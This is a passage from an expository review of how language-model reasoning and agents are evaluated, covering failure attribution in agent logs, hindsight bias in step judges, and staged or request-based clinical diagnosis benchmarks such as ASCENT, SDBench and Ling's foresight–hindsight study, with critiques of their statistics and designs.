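Models have become much better at reading whole logs since those tests. Qi and colleagues gave newer models the entire log without the correct answer and asked them to identify the critical step. The table shows step accuracy in percent. The last column covers 86 logs from SWE-Bench Pro software-engineering tasks, with an average of 120 steps per log.

| Method | Who&When, generated systems | Who&When, Magentic-One | SWE-Bench Pro |
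|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole log | 28.6 | 13.8 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole log | 46.8 | 20.7 | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, whole log | 46.8 | 27.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, whole log | 42.1 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| AgentRx, using Qwen3-235B | 41.3 | 25.9 | 5.8 |
| TrajDebug, using Qwen3-235B | 48.4 | 22.4 | 24.4 |

Every model in the table beats GPT-4o's whole-log scores by a wide margin. The older finding that whole-log judges are the worst at naming the step may therefore no longer hold, but Qi and colleagues didn't run the step-by-step method with the newer models. Two later papers, *BLADE* (2026) and *DeFA* (2026), still use all three reading methods as baselines on Who&When Pro, a successor benchmark with more kinds of agent system.

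A small trained model can also do well. *StepFinder* reads each log in both directions and identifies the right step in 29.6% of the generated logs and 23.0% of the Magentic-One logs. Replacing its two-way encoder with a one-way version cut the Magentic-One figure to 9.2%. The drop is only limited evidence that seeing later steps helps, because another part of the network still connected every step to every other, so later text could still affect the score.

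AgentRx (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) and TrajDebug both use limited text to look for errors and then use the whole log to find the cause. AgentRx generates rules that a run should obey. It takes some from the descriptions of the agent's tools and any written policy, and at each step it adds others based on the task and the log so far. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test that a program or a language model carries out. In one example, an agent looks up a product and reports 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx makes a rule that the number must match the tool's output, recounts, and records a violation with the evidence. A judge then reads the whole log and the list of violations to pick the critical step.

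Barke and colleagues also tried generating all the rules at once from the full log. Their table shows mixed results, although they write that step-by-step generation was consistently better. When the judge received the violations alone, step-by-step rules raised step accuracy from 47.4% to 61.5% on a collection of logs from older benchmarks. The difference was under two points on the other three sets of logs, and on Magentic-One the rules from the full log did slightly better. In Qi and colleagues' tests, AgentRx also had lower average accuracy than showing the same model the whole log (23.1% compared with 25.7%). AgentRx may need a stronger model, since its own paper used GPT-5.

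TrajDebug more strictly separates finding errors from judging their effects. It first checks each step against the log up to that point. To report an error, it must quote both the faulty claim or action and the earlier instruction, result or statement that it contradicts. It reads the later steps only after this check, to see whether the agent repaired the error and whether the error had a lasting effect, such as a wrong order that the agent can't cancel. A repaired error still counts if the repair took more than half the run. A final judge picks the cause from the errors that remain.

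Without the stage that tracks what became of each error, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 46.3% on customer-service logs and from 24.4% to 16.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. However, exact locations may matter less for fixing a run. When Qi and colleagues gave an agent feedback on its failed runs and let it try again, average success rose from 78.1% to 88.9% with TrajDebug's feedback and to 87.3% with feedback from a simple whole-log prompt.

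### Justified, useful or responsible

Much of the disagreement about later steps comes from using one label for three different questions.

| Question | What the judge needs | Pen problem |
|---|---|---|
| Was the step justified when the model wrote it? | The question, the earlier steps and the step | S2 was not |
| Was it useful? | The later steps as well | S3 was not, because S4 doesn't use it |
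| Did it cause the failure? | The whole trace, the correct answer and ideally a rerun | With 15 faulty pens, there is no failure. With 16, S2 causes one |

A justified step can still cause a failure. Suppose an agent books a train using the official timetable, which is out of date. The agent had no reason to doubt the timetable, so a prefix-only judge should pass the step, but a judge looking for the cause of the failure should identify that step. An unjustified step can also turn out not to cause a failure, as with the agent that miscounted its search results. In both cases, a single "correct" or "incorrect" label would be wrong about either whether the step was justified or whether it caused a failure.

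Which step counts as the cause of a failed run depends on how "cause" is defined. Barke and colleagues look for the first failure from which the agent never recovers. In one Who&When log, the original annotators marked a failure that the agent got past by switching from its web browser to its file reader. The first failure it never recovered from came later, when it invented a file path. Both labels come from people who had read the whole log.

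Rerunning the task gives a more direct test of cause. The tester corrects the step, has the model continue several times, and does the same from the uncorrected step. The step's effect is

P(success | corrected step) − P(success | original step).

With 16 faulty pens, correcting 82 to 80 should raise the success rate a lot, while correcting 83 to 81 with 15 faulty pens should change almost nothing. For an agent, this comparison also requires restoring its surroundings to their state at that step, which is easy in a simulation but may be impossible on the live web.

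### Running both views

To measure how much later text changes a judge's verdicts, a tester can have the same model label each step twice. The tester should collect the prefix-only labels first, as in CaSE, then show the model the whole trace in a separate call and again ask whether each step was justified by the text before it. This call should leave out the earlier labels, because the model may repeat them.

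When a step goes from pass to fail once the judge sees later steps, the judge may have found a real error with their help, or may have failed the step only because the solution ended badly. To tell which, the tester can ask the judge for an objection that relies only on the question, the earlier steps and the step itself. A new judge who sees only that text and the objection then decides whether the objection holds. The objection "96 − 15 is 81" would pass this test, but "The model never uses the boxes" would fail because it relies on later steps, and should be recorded under usefulness instead.

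Changes from fail to pass need the same check. A later step may explain something the judge had misunderstood, or a right answer may have made the judge lenient. The tester should report changes in each direction, separately for traces with right answers and traces with wrong ones. The tester should also run the prefix-only judge twice to see how many labels change by chance.

Suppose two prefix-only runs disagree on 40 of 1,000 steps, while the prefix-only and full-trace labels disagree on 90. Sixty of those 90 steps go from pass to fail with the full trace, and a new judge that sees only the prefix upholds 45 of the 60 objections. The report should then state that the prefix-only judge probably missed about 45 errors, that 15 objections depended on later text, and that 30 steps went from fail to pass.

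## Giving the tested model a case in stages

Unlike the methods so far, which limit what the judge sees, staged disclosure gives the tested model one part of a case at a time and requires a conclusion at each stage. Several tests of this kind come from medicine, where doctors also have to form a first opinion before a patient's test results arrive.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, turned 1,238 US medical licensing exam questions into 3,078 staged problems. An exam question usually describes the patient in one paragraph, test results included. Choi and colleagues divided each paragraph into the sections of a hospital record: chief complaint, present illness, physical examination, laboratory results, imaging and other results. Each stage has findings f, an impression i (the disorders or body system to suspect so far) and a rationale r. At stage t, the tested model reads

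Xₜ = (f₀, i₀, r₀), …, (fₜ₋₁, iₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁), fₜ

and has to write iₜ, or in some runs both rₜ and iₜ. Stage 0 is the chief complaint, which is only a few words long, so i₀ and r₀ are empty and the grading starts at stage 1.

### One patient in stages

Choi and colleagues give this worked example in a prompt for drafting cases:

| Stage | New findings | Reference impression |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Chief complaint | Fatigue, joint pain | None |
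| 1: Present illness | 29-year-old African American woman with extreme fatigue and pain in joints on both sides | Autoimmune diseases |
| 2: Laboratory results | Rheumatoid factor, anti-Smith and anti-dsDNA antibodies; positive syphilis test; one clotting test prolonged, the others normal | Antiphospholipid syndrome |

Antiphospholipid syndrome is an autoimmune disorder that causes blood clots and miscarriages. The original exam question is what further evaluation would probably reveal, and the answer is a history of miscarriages. In the staged version, the stage 1 input leaves out the antibody results. At stage 2, the model receives them along with the stage 1 reference impression, "autoimmune diseases", and the rationale for it.

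GPT-4.1 acts as the judge. It compares each diagnosis with the reference and labels it a correct match, too specific, too broad or unrelated. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P (precision) is the share of the model's diagnoses that match the reference and R (recall) is the share of reference diagnoses that the model found, both pooled over all the problems. If a model answered "autoimmune disease" and "hypothyroidism" at stage 1, P would be 0.5, R would be 1 and F1 would be 0.67.

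### Scores by stage

The table gives F1 when the models wrote only the impression. None of these models is current.

| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 and later | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on ASCENT | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
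| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

Choi and colleagues may be right to conclude that language models reason poorly when they have little evidence, but the scores also depend on how precisely a diagnosis has to match. In a check on the judge, GPT-4.1 labelled 225 of 313 diagnoses correct, 51 too specific, 24 too broad and 13 unrelated. These are probably o3-mini's answers, since 225 out of 313 is 72%, the same as its precision. If so, most of its wrong answers were too specific or too broad. When GPT-5.2 judged the same diagnoses, it accepted 248, and the F1 rose by 0.08.

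The level of detail that the reference requires can also change between stages. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), 29 models correctly diagnosed a relapsed leukemia in the first round, and 26 of them scored lower by the third. Most declines of this kind ended in a partly correct diagnosis, because the models used some of the molecular findings but were not precise enough for full credit.

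GPT-5.2 scores low in ASCENT mainly because it lists too many diagnoses. Its recall was 0.65, not far below o3-mini's 0.71, but its precision was 0.44 compared with o3-mini's 0.72. A careful doctor might want to keep some of the extra diagnoses in mind. Choi and colleagues instead attribute the ranking to o3-mini's specialization in reasoning. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their use of GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode too.

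The rise after stage 1 could also come from copying. From stage 2 on, the model's input includes the previous reference impression. When new findings were not decisive, the annotators kept the old impression and added a stock sentence saying so. A model that copied the previous impression would be right at every such stage. Choi and colleagues do not report how well copying alone would score, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from reading the new findings.

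### Gold history and own history

ASCENT's main scores use gold history, meaning that the record of earlier stages contains the reference conclusions, whatever the tested model wrote. A mistake at stage 1 therefore doesn't lower the score at stage 2, just as the conditional convention keeps a mistake at one step from lowering the scores of later steps. The alternative is own history, in which the record contains the model's earlier conclusions, right or wrong. Own history is closer to real use, where nobody supplies the right answers between stages.

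*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) tested systems that answer a series of questions about a passage. Each system saw the earlier questions with either the reference answers (gold history) or its own answers (own history). The best system's F1 was 67.7 out of 100 with gold history and 61.2 with own history, while the score of a system called GraphFlow fell from 64.9 to 49.6. GraphFlow ranked above a simpler system based on BERT, an early language model, with gold history, but below it with own history. People who talked to both systems and checked their answers also ranked GraphFlow lower, so a test with gold history can put the worse system ahead.

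Using the system's own answers as the conversation history causes a different problem, because the next question may depend on a reference answer that the system never gave. In one conversation, the system said it couldn't answer the first question, which was about a band's first song, and the next question was "How did it fare?" Li and colleagues found that 23% of the questions became invalid in ways like this.

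Staged medical cases have a milder version of this problem. The doctor ordered the antibody tests at stage 2 because the patient seemed to have an autoimmune disease. A model that suspected a thyroid disorder at stage 1 would receive the results even though it had no reason to order the tests. The results still make sense, but they also point to what the doctor suspected.

### The fall from 0.72 to 0.10

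Choi and colleagues also ran o3-mini with own history, and its scores collapsed:

| Stage | Gold history | Own history | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.14 | −0.52 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.10 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.03 | −0.78 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.00 | −0.62 |
| Overall | 0.72 | 0.10 | −0.62 |

They also report that o3-mini gave a wrong impression in 275 cases and recovered in none of them. They call error propagation a fundamental obstacle to clinical use.

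The stage 1 score doesn't fit that explanation, because the model has no earlier impression to inherit at that stage. It should read the same text under both conditions, yet its score fell by 0.52. Chance can't explain a drop that large, since the 95% confidence interval for the overall gold-history score runs only from 0.67 to 0.76. The appendix describes the same 305 problems and the same judge, with five repeats and a majority vote, and mentions no change to the prompt. Something else probably differed between the runs, such as the prompt format or how a program extracted the answers.

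At stage 1, o3-mini's score with its own history was about a fifth of its score with the gold history. If the same unknown cause reduced later scores by the same proportion, o3-mini would score about 0.16 at stage 2 and 0.17 at stage 3 before any carried error. The reported scores are 0.10 and 0.03. By this rough estimate, carried error would account for about 0.06 of the 0.64 drop at stage 2 and 0.14 of the 0.78 drop at stage 3.

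Another of their experiments also suggests a small effect. On 75 cases, they kept the gold history but altered the most recent impression. o3-mini's F1 was 0.67 with the correct impression, 0.65 with an unrelated diagnosis and 0.62 with one that was too specific. At stage 2 there is only one earlier impression, so replacing it with a wrong one should closely resemble giving the model its own history after a mistake. Yet the planted errors lowered F1 by at most 0.05, while the model's own history lowered it by 0.64 at that stage. The Qwen model trained on ASCENT shows the same discrepancy, scoring 0.63 after an unrelated impression but 0.01 overall with its own history. Its score did fall to 0.15 when the planted impression was too broad, so it may have learned to depend on a precise record.

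The appendix reports a first wrong impression in 275 of 305 cases, which can't be right. The 305 test items are stages from only about 124 patients, a tenth of the original questions, and each patient can have only one first wrong impression. If the analysis treated each stage as a separate case, no case had a later stage in which to recover, so the count of recoveries had to be zero.

Models can recover in other staged tests. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) revealed 1,035 cases part by part. They showed the question and answer options first, told the model to wait until it had enough evidence to answer, and let it revise its answer later. On 600 exam cases, o4-mini's first answers were right 76.3% of the time and its final answers 93.6%, close to the 95.3% it reached when given each case in full. Across the models, changes from wrong to right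 were up to 10.6 times as common as the reverse, though the smallest model's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 29.8%. Multiple choice makes recovery easier than in ASCENT because the right diagnosis is always among the options, but these results are hard to reconcile with a recovery rate of zero.

A diagnosis can also stay wrong because the case is hard, not because the model carried an earlier error forward. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) let the tested model request its own findings but used a fresh call for each diagnosis, with no record of earlier diagnoses. The model was right for 33.1% of 181 patients after three requests and 42.0% after six. At least 45 patients therefore had a wrong diagnosis both times, although the second call couldn't have carried over the first mistake.

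A tester could separate these effects by running every stage three times, with gold history, with own history and with the findings alone. Comparing own history with findings alone would show the effect of the model's earlier conclusions. Comparing gold history with findings alone would show how much the reference conclusions help. All three inputs are identical at stage 1, so any difference there beyond chance means the test has a fault.

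### Hindsight in the reference labels

Staged disclosure hides later findings from the tested model, but ASCENT's annotators had the complete exam question. Four physicians labelled 680 of the questions, starting from a small model's drafts. For the other 558, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the drafts by sorting an existing chain of reasoning about the full question into the sections of a hospital record. A physician and a medical student reviewed these drafts and left 57.1% of them unchanged. So for about 320 questions, a quarter of the set, the reference impressions came unchanged from a model that had worked from the whole case.

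Each impression was supposed to reflect only the findings up to that stage, but nothing prevented the annotators from using later ones. Fischhoff's students couldn't set aside an ending they had read, even when he asked them to.

The worked example may show the effect. According to the reference rationale at stage 2, anti-Smith and anti-dsDNA antibodies are specific for lupus. But the reference impression is antiphospholipid syndrome alone, the diagnosis that leads to the exam answer. A model that answered "lupus" would probably get no credit, and one that named both diseases would lose precision.

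Hindsight should matter most at stage 1, when the findings fit many diseases and only the annotator knows which one the patient has. It would lower the early scores of any model or doctor. Choi and colleagues write that healthcare professionals "can readily capture early clinical clues", but they didn't test any, and they list a human baseline as future work. The labels would be better if physicians wrote each impression before seeing the next section. Comparing those labels with ASCENT's would show how much hindsight affected the current ones.

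The case text can contain hindsight too. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that later findings partly reflect what earlier doctors suspected, because doctors choose tests to check their suspicions. Even a negative anti-dsDNA result would suggest that a doctor had considered lupus.

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much easier retrospective text makes a diagnosis. For each of 1,053 emergency admissions, they asked four models to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses. The models were right 25.4% of the time given a reconstruction of what the hospital knew on arrival. Accuracy was 39.7% with summaries like those in existing benchmarks, which a language model writes from later notes, and 45.3% with the history section of the discharge summary. Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version left the gaps almost unchanged. The arrival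 records lack the doctor's interview with the patient, so some of the gap comes from information that a doctor would legitimately have had. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of hindsight.

The order of the stages can also depend on the answer. *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds staged cases from 24 published reports. The model first gets the history, examination and routine tests, then the medical images one at a time without captions, and finally the results that point most directly to the diagnosis. Choosing those results requires knowing the diagnosis. A fixed order has the advantage of testing how well a model reads evidence separately from how well it chooses tests. Even after the last stage, o4-mini's F1 for the final diagnosis was only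 0.35 and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 0.25. A model judge still gave o4-mini's reasoning 4.54 out of 5 for coherence, and 2.29 for usefulness.

In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), psychiatrists mark the earliest section of a case at which there is enough information for a diagnosis, rather than giving a reference diagnosis at every stage. The tested model can either commit to a diagnosis or ask for more information and get the next section. This design can catch a model that guesses the right diagnosis too early, even though ASCENT would count that guess as a success.

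### An evidence boundary for the grader

In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) tried to write the information rule into the grading instructions. Their rubric, first released in September 2026, scores several aspects of a response from 1 to 5. It sets an "evidence boundary" for grading the model's summary of the patient's problem, which means the grader may use only information that the model had received or obtained before a stated decision point. The grader must not expect the model to know undisclosed findings or the eventual diagnosis.

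Similarly, a defensible list of possible diagnoses doesn't lose marks just because the eventual diagnosis wasn't at the top. At stage 1 of the worked example, a model could put autoimmune disease first, give thyroid disease and infection as alternatives, and still score well. ASCENT's scoring would count both alternatives as errors.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish what the case contains, what the model obtained and what its response used. Suppose a model could have asked the woman about past pregnancies but didn't. If the question was essential, the grader would record a failure to seek information. The model's summary would lose marks only if it had a fault of its own, such as unjustified certainty. The grader also gives each underlying error one identifier, so that one omission doesn't look like several independent mistakes.

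Nobody has tested whether graders agree when they use the rubric, or whether its scores correlate with clinical skill. The grader may read the full case to look for missed questions but must disregard the undisclosed parts when scoring the summary, which looks hard to do. It would be safer to have one grader score the summary from the disclosed findings alone and another look for missed questions.

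### Staged tests outside medicine

Mathematics problems avoid the trouble with reference labels because a tester can compute the right conclusion at each stage. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) splits existing tasks, including grade-school problems from GSM8K, into parts and reveals them over a conversation. The first part gives the overall question, and each later part adds one detail.

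The pen problem would start with "How many bags are full?", to which the only sound reply is that there isn't enough information. Once the model is told that there are 12 boxes of 8 pens and that each bag holds 9, the right answer is 10. When it is told that 15 pens are faulty, the right answer changes to 9. Each reference answer uses only the information given by that stage, and the last stage tests whether the model revises an answer that was right at the stage before.

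Yan, Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities*, use a stricter design. They split a question into parts Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and the response at stage i depends only on

Rᵢ ← Qᵢ, Rᵢ₋₁.

In Yan and colleagues' setup, the model sees the current part of the question and its own previous response, but not the earlier parts, so it has no access to anything that response left out. ASCENT keeps all the earlier findings in view, so a model can reread them and revise its answer. Yan and colleagues' setup is the purest form of own history, although they use only two stages in practice.

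Multiple-choice questions can be given in two stages. In the first, the tested model writes an answer without seeing the options. In the second, a model sees that answer and the options, but not the question, and picks the closest option. This prevents the tested model from working backwards from the options. In an ordinary test, one small model started a quantum mechanics problem correctly and then changed its expression to match an option. With the options hidden, its reasoning was correct throughout.

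For word problems, the first stage replaces the numbers with letters. The pen problem would have *a* boxes of *b* pens, with *c* faulty pens in total and the rest packed into bags of *d*. The model should answer (*ab* − *c*)/*d*, rounded down. The second stage turns the formula into code and fills in the numbers. The model couldn't make the slip in S2, because a program would do the subtraction.

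The table compares accuracy in percent under an ordinary test and under the cascaded one, with each model handling its own second stage. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The word problems are 100 questions from GSM8K.

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.7 → 31.8 | 32 → 40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3 → 31.3 | 21 → 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3 → 30.3 | 76 → 75 |
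| Qwen2.5-14B | 41.4 → 40.4 | 80 → 85 |
| Phi-4 | 58.1 → 51.5 | 52 → 91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 47.0 → 42.4 | 87 → 95 |

The gap between the best and worst models on GPQA-Diamond shrinks from 37.4 points to 21.2, and Yan and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests exaggerate the differences between models. The larger models' losses suggest that they got some help from the options. The smaller models' gains are harder to interpret. Llama's 20.7% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it may have had trouble with the answer format. On the word problems, some of the improvement probably comes from handing the arithmetic to a program.

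Yan and colleagues also checked the second stage by giving it explanations written by experts in place of a model's free answer. On the larger GPQA set that includes these questions, it picked the right option at least 95% of the time. So the second stage rarely picks a wrong option when given a good answer, but this check doesn't measure how often it picks the right option when given a bad one. Only the final choice is scored, so a first response with faulty reasoning still passes if it ends up closest to the right option.

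## Letting the tested model ask for its evidence

In staged disclosure, the tester chooses which findings the model sees. In a clinic, somebody has to ask for each finding, so some tests give the model only a sentence or two about the patient and make it request the rest. A judge could then label each request as sensible or not, given what the model knew at the time. A request can be sensible even if the result turns out to be uninformative.

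### A gatekeeper with the case file

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench, which uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The tested model, or a doctor in its place, starts with a short summary of a case. One summary describes a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding around the tonsils that antibiotics haven't helped. The model or doctor can then ask about the patient's history or examination, order tests, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

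A second model, o4-mini, acts as gatekeeper. It has the whole case file, including the diagnosis, and follows rules that physicians devised. It releases only what a question or test would reveal in a real clinic, refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results. It reports a finding that would settle the diagnosis only when the tested model orders the exact test that shows it.

A published case includes results for only some of the tests that a doctor might want. In pilot studies, many requests were for details missing from the file, and the gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available". That reply turned out to give the model a hint. If a model requests a thyroid test and a liver test and gets a result only for the liver, it can guess that the liver matters, because the patient's own doctors tested it. The reply also discouraged reasonable lines of inquiry that those doctors hadn't followed.

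Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper make up a realistic result whenever the file had none. The result has to fit the rest of the case and isn't marked as made up. Physicians then read 508 real and made-up replies, looking for clues to the diagnosis and other faults. They flagged eight as possible problems and agreed after discussion that none revealed the diagnosis.

That check would catch a clue within a single reply but could miss a pattern across many replies. For example, if made-up results were nearly always normal, an abnormal result would reveal to the model that it was following the same line of investigation as the original doctors.

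### Scoring the diagnosis and the bill

SDBench scores both accuracy and cost, because a model scored only on accuracy could order any number of tests without lowering its score. A third model, o3, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The cost is $300 for each visit plus the price of every test, with most prices taken from one US health system's price list.

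The cost score can show the value of a good question. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The model o3, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis for $3,431. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, in which one model plays a panel of five doctors, asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

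The 2025 accuracy figures are out of date. Microsoft published a newer study in *Science* in October 2026 and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO got 83% of the difficult cases right. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would usually bring in specialists for the harder cases.

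These scores don't cover the model's inferences along the way. MAI-DxO keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions and updates it after each finding, so a tester could grade the list at every turn, but SDBench doesn't. A model that ordered a test for a bad reason and happened to find the answer would be penalized only for the price of the test.

According to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), Rao and colleagues scored an intermediate step, listing the conditions to consider, in a *JAMA Network Open* study. They found that models were highly accurate on final diagnoses but did worse at this step.

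### Knowing, recognizing and seeking

A model that asks for its own evidence can fail because it doesn't know the disease, can't tell which findings matter, or doesn't ask for them. Ling tried to separate these causes in *From Hindsight to Foresight*. The study began with 320 cases, each made up of an opening description and a list of single facts. It kept 181 that the tested model had diagnosed correctly when shown the whole case.

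In the foresight condition, the model sees the opening description and makes one request at a time. A program returns at most one fact per request. In the hindsight condition, the same model reads every fact in the case, but not the diagnosis, and ranks the most useful ones. In both conditions, the model then diagnoses the case in a fresh call, from the opening description and the facts selected so far.

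Ling's main text names GPT-5.5 as the tested model, but the appendices name DeepSeek V3.2 as the tested model and GPT-5.5 as the grader. The appendices are probably right because they give the exact settings for each role. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses. For the last column, the hindsight list in each case is cut to the number of facts the foresight model had obtained.

| Requests | Cases | Foresight | Hindsight, one fact per request | Hindsight, matched number of facts |
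|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 181 | 33.1 | 73.5 | 63.0 |
| 6 | 181 | 42.0 | 75.7 | 70.7 |
| 12 | 140 | 47.9 | 77.1 | 69.3 |

The last row covers only the cases with at least twelve facts beyond the opening description. Ling's main results also include figures of 52.5% and 77.3% for twelve requests on all 181 cases. But according to an appendix, this group stopped at six requests and the study estimated nothing beyond that, so the 140-case figures are safer.

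After three requests, the gap between foresight and hindsight is 40.3 percentage points. By then the foresight model has only 2.09 facts on average, because some requests return nothing new. Matching the number of facts leaves a gap of 29.8 points. So having fewer facts explains about a quarter of the original gap, and the rest comes from which facts the model had.

The model had correctly diagnosed every chosen case when given all the information, which mostly rules out a lack of knowledge about the disease. A few of those successes may have been luck, since repeating the full-case diagnosis in an earlier screen of ten models changed whether it was right 9.1% of the time. The hindsight score measures how well the model identifies useful evidence it has already been given. The foresight score also depends on whether the model can request that evidence before seeing the results.

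To check whether the missing facts mattered, Ling took cases the model had misdiagnosed in foresight and added the fact it had ranked first in hindsight. In 33 cases, tested at five points in the sequence of requests, this corrected 39% to 49% of the wrong diagnoses, while adding a different fact from the same case corrected 3% to 9%. A similar experiment on 114 cases found a much smaller effect, 16.7% against 5.3%, and Ling doesn't explain the difference. In both experiments, most diagnoses stayed wrong even with the top-ranked fact, so the model's failure to ask for it can't fully explain the errors.

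The gap also depends on which cases are used. On 59 cases that Ling gave to four models, DeepSeek V3.2 had a gap of 20.3 points, half its gap on the full set. On the same cases, GPT-5.5 was right 47.5% of the time after three requests and 66.1% with three hindsight facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.2% and 62.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Requests that return nothing new

The model made 1,086 requests in the first six turns of the 181 cases. Of these, 58.7% returned a new fact, 25.3% returned a fact the model already had, and 16.0% matched nothing in the case. The share of new facts fell from 90.6% on the first request to 41.4% on the sixth. Some decline is natural as the model uses up its obvious questions.

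But the program itself caused some of these failures. It picks a fact mainly by counting the words that the fact shares with the request. One request for a blood count and inflammatory markers returned a blood pressure reading, which then counted as a new fact.

That request comes from the case Ling uses to show a model missing key evidence. A 22-year-old man has a painful, swollen ring finger because he tore a tendon when the finger caught in another player's jersey. In hindsight, the model ranks two facts highest: how the injury happened and the man's inability to bend the finger's end joint. The foresight model obtained neither fact and diagnosed an infected joint.

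However, the model asked about range of motion in its third request, and the program returned a finding of tenderness that the model already had. In its sixth request, the model asked about the history of the injury, and the program found no match. So the model seems to have asked for both key facts without getting them. Ling acknowledges that these results can't separate poor requests from poor matching. An unknown part of the gap is therefore due to the program's matching.

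Ling also replaced free-text requests with a menu of 103 items, such as a skin examination, to test whether wording was the problem. On 120 cases, accuracy after three requests was 31.7% with either method, compared with 75.0% in hindsight. Ling concludes that wording can't explain the gap. But the menu choices went through the same matching program, so this test doesn't rule out bad matching as a cause.

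In a lupus case, the model chose the skin examination three times in a row and got no match each time, although the file described a butterfly-shaped rash on the face. The menu prompt listed the facts obtained so far but not the choices that had failed, so the model had no record of having tried this one. That may be why 47% of menu requests returned a repeated fact, compared with 26% of free-text requests on the same cases.

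The requests that followed a failed one also suggest that the matching caused some of the failures. After a free-text request matched nothing, the next one found a new fact 65% of the time if it stayed in the same category, such as physical examination, and 28% of the time if it moved to another. This is what one would expect if the model had asked for the right thing in words that the program didn't recognize. However, only 26 requests stayed in the same category, and the cases may have differed in other ways.

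### Why the hindsight score isn't a fair target

Even with perfect matching, no model should be expected to reach the hindsight score. The hindsight list contains the facts that turned out to be useful, but a model that asks in advance has to allow for every result a test might give. Before the test, the chance of a correct diagnosis after a request is

Σ P(r) × P(correct diagnosis | r),

where the sum runs over the possible results r.

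Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right with no further evidence. Test A raises the chance to 90% if it is positive, which happens one time in ten, and otherwise leaves it at 30%. Test B raises it to 50% whatever the result. On average, the chance is 36% with A and 50% with B, so the model should order B. But when A would be positive, a model that picks facts in hindsight will choose A, and the sensible request for B will look like a mistake.

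In one of Ling's cases, a 50-year-old man has had a cough for two months because of Valley fever, a fungal infection. The fact ranked first in hindsight is a pathology report that describes the fungus in his tissue, but few doctors would begin with a biopsy for a cough. The fact ranked second is that he had been hiking near Phoenix, which a good question about recent travel could have revealed. Adding either fact led the model to the right diagnosis.

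The model that ranks the facts isn't told the diagnosis, but it can often work it out from the complete case and then choose the facts that confirm it. Ling calls the hindsight score an upper reference and says it doesn't show that the whole gap is avoidable.

Some of the gap is probably avoidable. REFINE, a more structured way of asking questions, raised accuracy from 23.5% to 38.0% on 200 cases from another benchmark, with up to 16 turns each. The hindsight score was 53.0%, so REFINE closed about half the gap without seeing any results in advance. A fairer target would be the accuracy of doctors who start from the same opening descriptions and question the same program.

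### Scoring the requests themselves

Ling also tried to score single requests. At each of 138 usable decision points, the study measured how much the fact the model obtained raised its stated probability of the right diagnosis, and compared that with the effect of a few other facts it could have received. On a scale from 0 for the least useful fact in the group to 1 for the most useful, the model's choices averaged 0.40, and they were the best available only 7.2% of the time.

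This looks worse than it is, because the comparison group deliberately included facts that ranked highly in hindsight. The probabilities are also unstable. When Ling repeated the question with identical evidence, the model's most likely diagnosis stayed the same only about 75% of the time. The score also still depends on how the result turned out.

*DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores only the tested model's requests for evidence. The tested model gets the final diagnosis at the start and has 15 turns to recover the evidence that led to it. Another model, which has the details of a published case report, answers each request with one matching finding or says that none is available. The score compares the kinds of information the tested model requested, such as imaging or pathology, with those in the report, and checks whether they came in the same order.

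Across 225 cases, the four tested models requested 53% to 67% of the relevant kinds of information, weighted by importance. They found nothing available in 25% to 35% of their turns, and 10% to 20% of their requests were redundant. Wang and colleagues also tried a fixed checklist of questions on 16 of the cases. All four models recovered more of the findings than the checklist did, but for two of them the difference could have been due to chance.

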